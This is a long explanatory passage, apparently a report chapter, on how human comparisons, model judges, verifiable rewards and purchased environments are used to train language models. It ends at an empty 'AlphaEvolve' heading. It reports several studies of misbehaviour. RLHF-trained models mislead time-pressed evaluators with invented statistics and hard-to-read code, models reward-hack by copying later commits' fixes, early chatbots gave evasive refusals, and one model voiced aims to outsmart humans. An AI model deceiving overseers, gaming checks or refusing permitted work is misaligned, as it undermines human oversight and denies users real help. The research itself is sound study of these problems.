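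Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. The further training of the largest model used less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Some of the improvement came from training on comparisons, but copying the contractors' answers had already made the model clearly better. The models may have learned only the tastes of the 40 people who then judged the results. This is less likely because a separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, though they came from the same suppliers.

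The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. If every pair were equally hard and people erred independently, 73 percent agreement would mean that each contractor picked the generally preferred answer about 84 percent of the time, so roughly one label in six went against the general preference. Some of that is carelessness and some is real difference of opinion, but the data can't be used to separate the two because most comparisons were judged by a single contractor, again to save money.

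Instructions to labellers can also affect the model in unwanted ways. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated the answer that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model predicts how people would judge an output, and training favours outputs with high predicted scores. Some of these outputs are good, but others score highly because of errors in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for example, was biased towards long summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher only 63 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 percent of the time.

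"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) also tested the effect of training a summariser too strongly against a reward model. Using an earlier reward model, the researchers trained several versions of the summariser with increasing pressure to score well, and people judged the summaries from each. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is called over-optimisation, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

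Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect properly was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

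One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Here the gold reward closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant α reflects how much true quality the first steps bring, and β how fast the reward model goes wrong further out. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, keeping the best of 10 answers improves the gold reward by 0.83, and keeping the best of about 150 improves it by 1. That is the peak. The best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, improves it by only 0.66, less than the best of 10 did. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

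Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to answers unlike any in the training comparisons. If longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw. Random error in the reward model would not by itself explain the decline. If the learned reward were the true reward plus well-behaved noise, training would partly favor answers that scored too high by chance, and quality would rise more slowly than the score but would still rise.

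Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. To limit how far the model drifted from its starting point, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues had subtracted a penalty from its reward as it drifted. In tests by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting point, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

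The remaining remedy is to ask people again. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Gao and colleagues estimated the value of fresh feedback for a reinforcement-learning run split into k equal stages, with a new reward model fitted before each. By their formula, the split adds βd log k to the final quality, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. They hadn't tested this, and expected it to fail for large k. If the formula is roughly right, each further gain of the same size requires doubling the number of labelling rounds, and training has to wait for people at every round.

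The gold reward model also leaves out the problem that people can be fooled, because its scores are correct by definition. Fresh comparisons can't fix this problem. In one early experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it had grasped a ball.

Training has since come to rely less on human comparisons and more on ratings by other models and rewards computed by programs. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the last stages of training still typically involve learning a reward model of user preferences. Using a large model in place of human raters, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found that the best achievable quality grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

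## Models take over the rating, 2022 to 2026

The crowd workers who compared answers for Anthropic's early chatbots tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests, and the chatbots learned to meet many sensitive questions with some version of "I can't answer that". To correct this with human feedback, the company would have had to change the workers' instructions and buy new comparisons, typically tens of thousands of them. A language model can relabel the old pairs as soon as somebody edits its instructions. Partly to avoid the wait, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave the harmfulness ratings to a model judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person.

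Developers also wanted to replace or assist raters because models had begun to produce answers that raters couldn't reliably judge. A cheap judge that agrees with people reduces cost and delay, but it doesn't solve this problem.

### Sixteen principles instead of harm labels

Bai and colleagues started with a model that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

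The program then adds an instruction to identify what is harmful about the answer, and the model writes in its critique that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program next adds an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against hacking. Bai and colleagues produced four such revisions for each prompt, each time drawing the instructions at random from a list of 16 principles, part of what they called the constitution. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

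The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model received both answers and a principle from a second list of 16, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and assigned each answer a probability. If it put 70 percent on answer A, the label was 0.7. These graded labels worked much better than a plain A or B. The researchers mixed these 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran the usual reinforcement learning.

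People still wrote the principles, some sample critiques and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. They also provided all the helpfulness labels and made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the results. But the method changed who decided what counts as harmful. Outsiders can read a short list of principles far more easily than thousands of separate verdicts, but a few researchers had picked the list, by their own account in a fairly ad hoc way.

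In the tests, crowd workers rated the new model as less harmful than one trained on human labels. The comparison favoured the new method because these workers were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, while the human labels came from a period when workers rewarded evasion. Fresh human labels might have closed part of the gap, but the method was designed to avoid the need for them.

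The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made little difference to the harmlessness scores of large models. Over-optimisation appeared here too. Models trained for too long became harsh with users, or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to almost any provocative prompt.

### Six cents a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each of three tasks, the Google team trained one small model on human comparisons and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a much larger language model. People then judged the models' outputs.

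People preferred summaries from the model trained on human feedback to those from the starting model 73 percent of the time, and summaries from the model trained on AI feedback 71 percent of the time. When people compared the two trained models directly, each won half the time. Both methods made summaries longer, which explained part of their advantage. After a correction for length, their win rates against the starting model fell to 61 percent for human feedback and 59 percent for AI feedback. In helpful dialogue, the model trained on AI feedback beat the one trained on human feedback 52 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from half. On harmful requests, people rated 88 percent of its answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the model trained on human feedback and 64 percent for the model before reinforcement learning.

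Lee and colleagues estimated the cost at $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label. For the AI label, they assumed that the judge reads the pair twice, at 830 tokens (word fragments) per reading, and writes 61 tokens of reasoning each time. They used GPT-4's 2023 prices, although a different model made the labels. For the human label, they assumed 304 words of reading at a commercial labelling service's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. At these rates, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would cost about $43,000 from people and $3,900 from a model. These estimates exclude the cost of training raters and setting up the judge.

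The gain in speed may matter more, because a reward model needs fresh labels as training goes on. Lee and colleagues tried training without a learned reward model. The judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no reward model to go stale and no wait for labels. In 60 percent of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those from a version that first used the same judge to train a reward model.

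### What agreement with people can show

Developers usually validate a judge by having it label pairs that people have already labelled and counting how often the labels match. Lee and colleagues' best judge agreed with people on 78 percent of summary pairs, slightly more often than the people in Stiennon and colleagues' project had agreed with each other. This may not mean the judge is as good as a person, because Lee's team kept only pairs on which the human rater was confident, and those are presumably easier.

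The count also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the judge makes. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, nearly always the first. Their smallest judge chose the same position both times in 56 percent. The researchers averaged the verdicts from both orders, which cancels a preference for one position but not a preference for long or confident answers.

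Agreement with people was also an uncertain guide to the final model's quality. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for the judge, which agreed with people 76.1 percent of the time under the first set and 78.0 percent under the second. The reward models trained on those labels were in the reverse order, with 77.9 and 74.2 percent accuracy on human preferences. Yet people preferred the summaries from the second set 59 percent of the time, so a developer choosing by reward model accuracy would have chosen the worse set. This was a single pair of training runs, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

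When human raters make mistakes, the judge that agrees with them most may not be the most accurate. In an invented set of 100 pairs, raters choose the correct answer 80 times and a longer, wrong answer 20 times. A judge that always picks the correct answer agrees with them on 80 pairs. A judge with the same bias toward longer answers agrees on all 100, so a developer who selects judges by agreement will pick it. Detecting the problem requires answers established in another way, for example through experts with unlimited time, software tests or deliberately planted errors.

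### Raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to measure how training a model on human approval affects how well people check its output. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to check the choice against the passage. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

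For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward was based on the two easiest tests available for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points.

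| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while an earlier, more readable attempt at the same problem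 had passed 58 percent.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's training code. The code cut the passages to about a tenth of their length, and they estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given the passage. Neither the model being trained nor the reward models had the information to identify the right answer, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

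Chandna and colleagues then reran the version of the experiment with general chat preferences, using full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen replied that judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either, and the original team regarded the missing information as part of a realistic design. But their paper had not mentioned the missing information, and the earlier judges had other aids.

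Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so it remains true that quite small models (these had 7 billion parameters) can fool people who have only a few minutes. The size of the increase is poor evidence about ordinary training, in which the model and its judge can usually see the material. The programming result is less affected because the code truncated only about a third of the problems, but it needs a rerun with complete problems before anyone relies on it heavily. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. When they trained on the known answers, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

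### A model that looks for bugs

At OpenAI, language models caught more bugs in short pieces of code than human contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write such reviews for people to use when rating ChatGPT's answers.

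The team needed bugs whose location was known, so contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train the critic by RLHF. Knowing the bug made the rankings more consistent. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

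Contractors who compared reviews without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's to human ones more than 80 percent of the time for planted bugs and 63 percent of the time for mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own. The 63 percent figure is closer to real use, although a human rater had already noticed those mistakes, so they were easier than average for people to find. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors' reviews did worse mainly because they were shorter, then because the contractors did not know particular software libraries, and only then because the bugs were hard. More pay or time might get contractors to write longer reviews, but it would do little about their unfamiliarity with the libraries.

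The critic also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews by deleting or adding comments found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors read the answer and the critique, and in 24 percent of cases they agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 percent got a similarly low rating. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a contractor who has just read a criticism may be inclined to agree with it. Even so, the critic helped people find hundreds of faulty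 labels that would otherwise have gone into training.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better reviews lead to a better ChatGPT, because training separate models with and without the critic was too expensive. A critic that makes the same kind of mistake every time could even do harm, since a model in training can exploit consistent errors more easily than random ones. The code samples were also short, and none spanned several files, so the results provide little evidence about the long pieces of work that agents now produce.

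### Judges that resemble what they judge

The main objection to model judges is that they share the errors and preferences of the models they rate. Most judges learned from text similar to that used to train the rated models, and some started as the same model. If both have learned the same false claim, the judge rewards it and training makes it more common.

Two results show that such judges can still be useful. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the judge that scored answers directly was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, yet people preferred the trained model to that starting point 66 percent of the time. CriticGPT began from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT versions it was tested against, yet it found bugs in their code. A model looking for mistakes can evidently find some that it would have made while writing. However, CriticGPT had learned to find bugs by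 training on ones that people planted, and the 66 percent comes from human testers, who may have blind spots of their own.

A narrower version of the objection is that judges favour their own output, which researchers call self-preference. This is difficult to measure on ordinary text because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. A judge that picks its own summaries 60 percent of the time has a ten-point bias if careful readers would pick them 50 percent of the time, but only a two-point bias if they would pick them 58 percent of the time.

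Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem by having ten models judge sets of story requirements instead of written text. Models had selected the requirements from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, they showed no self-preference and slightly favoured other models' selections. When the selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Developers can remove this bias by hiding the author's name, which a judge used in training does not need. But ordinary answers do have a style, and the experiment can't rule out that judges favour a familiar one.

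These doubts haven't stopped the spread of model judges. According to a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers use them to label comparisons, evaluate finished models and, more recently, score answers against rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer that a program can check. If experts write the criteria, some of the work also returns to people. If a developer uses the same judge for training and for the final evaluation, an error in the judge will raise the score in both and look like progress.

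As a safeguard, developers can use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of cheap AI ones. If people and the judge label the same thousand pairs, and the judge chooses the longer answer more often than people do, the developer can estimate that bias and adjust for it in the hundred thousand pairs that only the judge labelled. Lee and colleagues gained nothing from simply pooling human and AI labels for summaries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as the textbook, finds that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost, and describes newer methods for combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Some of these methods are mathematically guaranteed to recover what people prefer, but the guarantees depend on good human labels. On tasks where raters can't tell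 right from wrong, the correction would make the judge more likely to repeat their mistakes.

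## Rewards computed by programs, 2024 to 2026

When a maths problem has one numerical answer, a program can compare a model's result with the known answer, so nobody has to read the solution to see whether the result is right. A program can also run code on test inputs and check the outputs. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward, and they call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Barber and Denain trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned from maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Their post, published by the research institute Epoch AI, draws on accounts from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers.

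The model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores them, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Developers using a reward model need fresh human comparisons as training continues, but the known answer to a maths problem stays correct, so the cycle can repeat thousands of times without waiting for anyone. The program checks only the final answer, though, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right number still gets the full reward.

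### Eight answers to one problem

A right answer to a problem that the model nearly always solves should change the model very little, while a rare success on a hard problem should change it a lot. Training therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the score the model normally gets on that problem. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method in RLHF, trains a second model to predict the baseline, and this second model is usually about as large as the first. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, avoided that expense with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the average score of a group of answers to the same problem as the baseline. Each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes it up or down, is

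A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's score, "mean" is the group's average score, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's scores differ.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the program gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of everything in the two correct answers, including any useless detours, and lowers the probability of everything in the other six. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate depends on how the software computes the standard deviation. A common alternative formula gives +1.62 and −0.54.

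If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the computing used on them does not improve the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation also shifts weight between problems, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. If one of eight answers to a problem is correct, the absolute values of the advantages add up to about 66 percent of the total for a problem with four correct answers. Without the division, the figure would be 44 percent. Some researchers drop the division because it favours problems that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, but the model then learns less from a rare success on a hard problem.

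### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model without first training it on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer earned one reward if its final result was correct or its code passed the tests, and another if its reasoning was between the required markers. The team decided against a learned reward model because models tend to exploit a reward model's errors in long training runs, and retraining it would have taken more computing.

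DeepSeek tracked the progress of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In the preprint of January 2025, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. The later version, published in *Nature*, gives a final score of 77.9 percent. The two final scores differ by about two problems on a 30-problem test, and even the lower one represents a gain of more than 16 problems. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the preprint's score to 86.7 percent. As training went on, the model also wrote longer solutions and began to recheck its own steps without having been shown how. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

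Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training needs hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation. That fairly describes the training stage, but the method only works if some of the sampled answers are correct. The base model could produce correct answers because it had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including, by the team's own account, web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

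The coding problems also drew on earlier human work. The team collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Neither site publishes its tests, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test inputs. The team kept the tests that known correct submissions passed and known incorrect ones failed. To make the more readable DeepSeek-R1, annotators rewrote samples of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results.

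### Why mathematics and code came first

Mathematics and programming contests had been producing problems with checkable answers for decades, and a computer can check an answer in seconds. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts this with training on readers' preferences, which are subjective. Mathematics is the easiest subject to set up because most problems need no tools or supporting software.

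Code also has the advantage that programmers keep records of their changes. lvwerra, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, counts 28 million public code repositories with more than a billion commits, or recorded changes. When a commit fixes a bug, the repository contains the faulty version, the repair and often a test that the first fails and the second passes. A developer can restore the faulty version, ask a model to fix it and run the test. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, data vendors also spend large sums on companies' private repositories for this purpose.

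Even so, a checkable task is only useful for training if the check is fast. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and DeepSeek-R1 improved little on those tasks. The bottleneck was the time needed to run the tests rather than human work.

### A model that sets its own problems

People still had to supply the problems, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to remove that step by having one model both set and solve coding tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The training software then hides the program, the input or the output, and the model has to recover it. For example, a program that adds the digits of a number returns 12 for the input 48. If the input is hidden, 39 is also a correct answer, because running the program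 on it also gives 12.

Before using a task, the software checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. The model then tries the task several times. If it always or never succeeds, it earns nothing for setting the task. Otherwise it earns 1 minus its success rate, so harder tasks that it can still solve earn more. A task solved in one of four attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in three of four earns 0.25.

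Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which other researchers had trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 48.6 but started from a different version of Qwen. A fairer comparison is with a model that started from the same version and was trained on 484,000 curated mathematics and coding examples. That model scored higher in mathematics (45.8 against 39.1) but far lower in coding (37.2 against 61.6). Coding tasks that a model sets for itself can therefore replace a large curated set for coding, but the curated problems still had an advantage in mathematics.

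The claim of "zero data" covers only this stage of training. People had written most of the code that Qwen learned from, and the researchers chose the kinds of task and wrote the rules for valid ones. The method can also only produce tasks whose answers Python can check. Someone still has to read the output, because a Llama model trained the same way sometimes generated disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called for further work on safety.

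### The price of a task

In commercial training, much of the human work has moved from judging answers to building environments where a program can judge them. An environment is the software the model acts in, such as a copy of a holiday-rental site. A task consists of an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a cloned website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

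Estimates differ on whether AI developers spend more on human data or on computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that the main data-labelling companies' combined revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. The comparison counts everything these companies sold but only the final training run of each model, leaving out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. Barber and Denain counted more of the computing and came to the opposite conclusion. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. These are different companies and one of the figures is only a plan, but the gap is large enough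 that human data is unlikely to be the larger expense overall.

For a single training run, human data can easily cost more than computing. Zhu and Kang cite MiniMax-M1, a model whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of computing. At a guessed price of $100 per sample, human-made data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. MiniMax may not have paid people for the samples at all. But human data would have cost more than the computing at any price above about $3.60 per sample, which buys very little of an expert's time.

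Sellers of expensive tasks argue that cheap ones waste computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that each task uses $2,400 of computing, assuming 64 attempts at $7.50 each and five uses of the task. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in a high figure. It also attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, which used 16. With 16 attempts, the figure would be $600. Even $600 is about the price of a task, so a broken task can waste as much money on computing as it cost to buy.

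Most of the money goes to people. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from model developers. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). At that rate, contractors earned around $400 million in six months. In July 2026 Mercor also bought Deeptune, a company that builds environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

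Coding agents can write environments too, and *The Training Grounds* (leehanchung, 2026) cites a system that does it for about $4 each. Quality is a bigger problem than supply. One researcher told Barber and Denain that most hastily generated website clones are too buggy to be useful. A founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is the "number one bottleneck". Contractors may secretly use a language model to write their tasks, so someone has to check for this. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅, 2026) reports that in China, where records of how people use an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (roughly $150 to $440), developers have begun to measure whether purchased data improves a model, and they drop suppliers whose data is messy.

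Difficulty needs checking as well, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Several interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At a 2 percent success rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 28 percent chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73 percent chance. A task that the model never solves may be useful later or may be impossible. A second expert has to try to solve it without seeing the answer to find out which.

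### Rubrics for work without a single right answer

No program can check a slide deck or medical advice against a correct answer, so developers ask experts to write rubrics. ChinaTalk reports that vendors might hire management consultants and professional designers for slides. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works with Mercor. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with colleagues and grade a model's answers against it. Such experts can earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour.

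Suppose a parent asks whether a child with a cough and a fever needs a doctor. A rubric might give four points for telling the parent to get help at once if the child struggles to breathe, three for asking the child's age, two for explaining how to bring the fever down and one for plain language. A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points. GRPO can then compare an answer that scored nine with one that scored five, just as it compares right and wrong answers in mathematics. The experts write the rubric once, and the judge can apply it to any number of answers. But the rubric covers only what the experts thought to include, so an answer that meets all four criteria and also recommends a dangerous dose would get full marks.

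The trade reports establish that developers are buying rubrics, but they don't measure how much the models improve. SemiAnalysis reports that practitioners call setting rewards for such open tasks a "dark art". DeepSeek's results show that training on checkable problems isn't enough. During the reasoning-focused stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, its AIME score rose from 59.0 to 74.0 percent, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose only from 50.1 to 55.8. The final stage added rewards from models trained on ranked answers, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so some of that gain may reflect the kinds of answers such models tend to rate highly. Guo and colleagues limited reinforcement learning on tasks without reliable rewards to hundreds of steps, because longer training gives the model more opportunity to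 exploit the reward.

### When the checker is wrong

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. This can happen even when a program does the checking, because a test covers only what its author thought to test. In bug-fixing tasks, models have searched for a published solution or looked through the repository's later commits, which contained the real programmers' fix. GRPO then makes this copying more common. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth copies the fix, the copy gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the model had worked out the fix itself.

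Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, but they did not say how often reward hacking occurs. Wen and colleagues measured one case in their experiment, where training rewarded success on two easy tests and a resulting program passed only 27 percent of the full set. The easy tests alone could not have revealed the problem, and developers working on a new kind of task usually have no fuller set to compare against.

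Checkers also reject correct work. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, after an audit found serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it covered, 虎嗅 reports. Many of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions. The auditors had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. If four of eight solutions are correct during training but the test accepts only two, the other two correct ones get −0.58 each, and the model learns to avoid them.

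A rising score can mean that the model is getting better or that it has found a gap in the tests, and a score stuck at zero can mean that the task is hard or that the grader is broken. Somebody who could do the task has to read the attempts to find out which and, if the grader is at fault, repair it and start the training again. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations", even though models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year. A more capable model may also find gaps that an earlier one missed, so a grader that has passed inspection may need to be inspected again. At an hour per task, inspecting 10,000 tasks once would take five people about a year.

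## Automating experiments that have a score, 2012 to 2026

Programs can score both answers and experiments. When a change is meant to lower a model's error on data kept out of training, measuring that error after each training run shows whether the change worked. Software can then read the result and choose what to try next, two steps of the research loop that people used to do.

Researchers began by automating the choice of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers in a network or the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the model. People used to tune these by hand or try every combination on a grid. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2012 that random combinations usually find better settings in the same number of runs, because only a few settings matter much and nobody knows in advance which. With two settings,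 a three-by-three grid tries three values of each in nine runs, while nine random runs try nine values of each. Sixty random runs have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of the best 5 percent of combinations, however many settings there are.

Random search ignores the results of earlier runs when it chooses the next one. Bayesian optimisation, which Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams applied to machine learning in another 2012 paper, fits a statistical model to those results. The model predicts the error of each untried combination and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then runs the combination with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far. Suppose the best error is 10 percent, and the model predicts 9.9 percent for combination A, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 10.3 percent for combination B, with a standard deviation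 of 1 point. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.11 points for A and 0.27 for B, so the program tries B, although B will probably be worse than the current best.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google extended automatic search from settings to the design of the network in 2016. In their neural architecture search, one network wrote descriptions of other networks layer by layer, and it was trained by reinforcement learning, with the accuracy of each described network after training as the reward. Their search on a standard set of small pictures trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs, the chips used for training. People still chose the options for each layer. The program could pick a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 or 7, and could use 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, but it could not try a kind of layer that wasn't on the list.

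### AlphaEvolve

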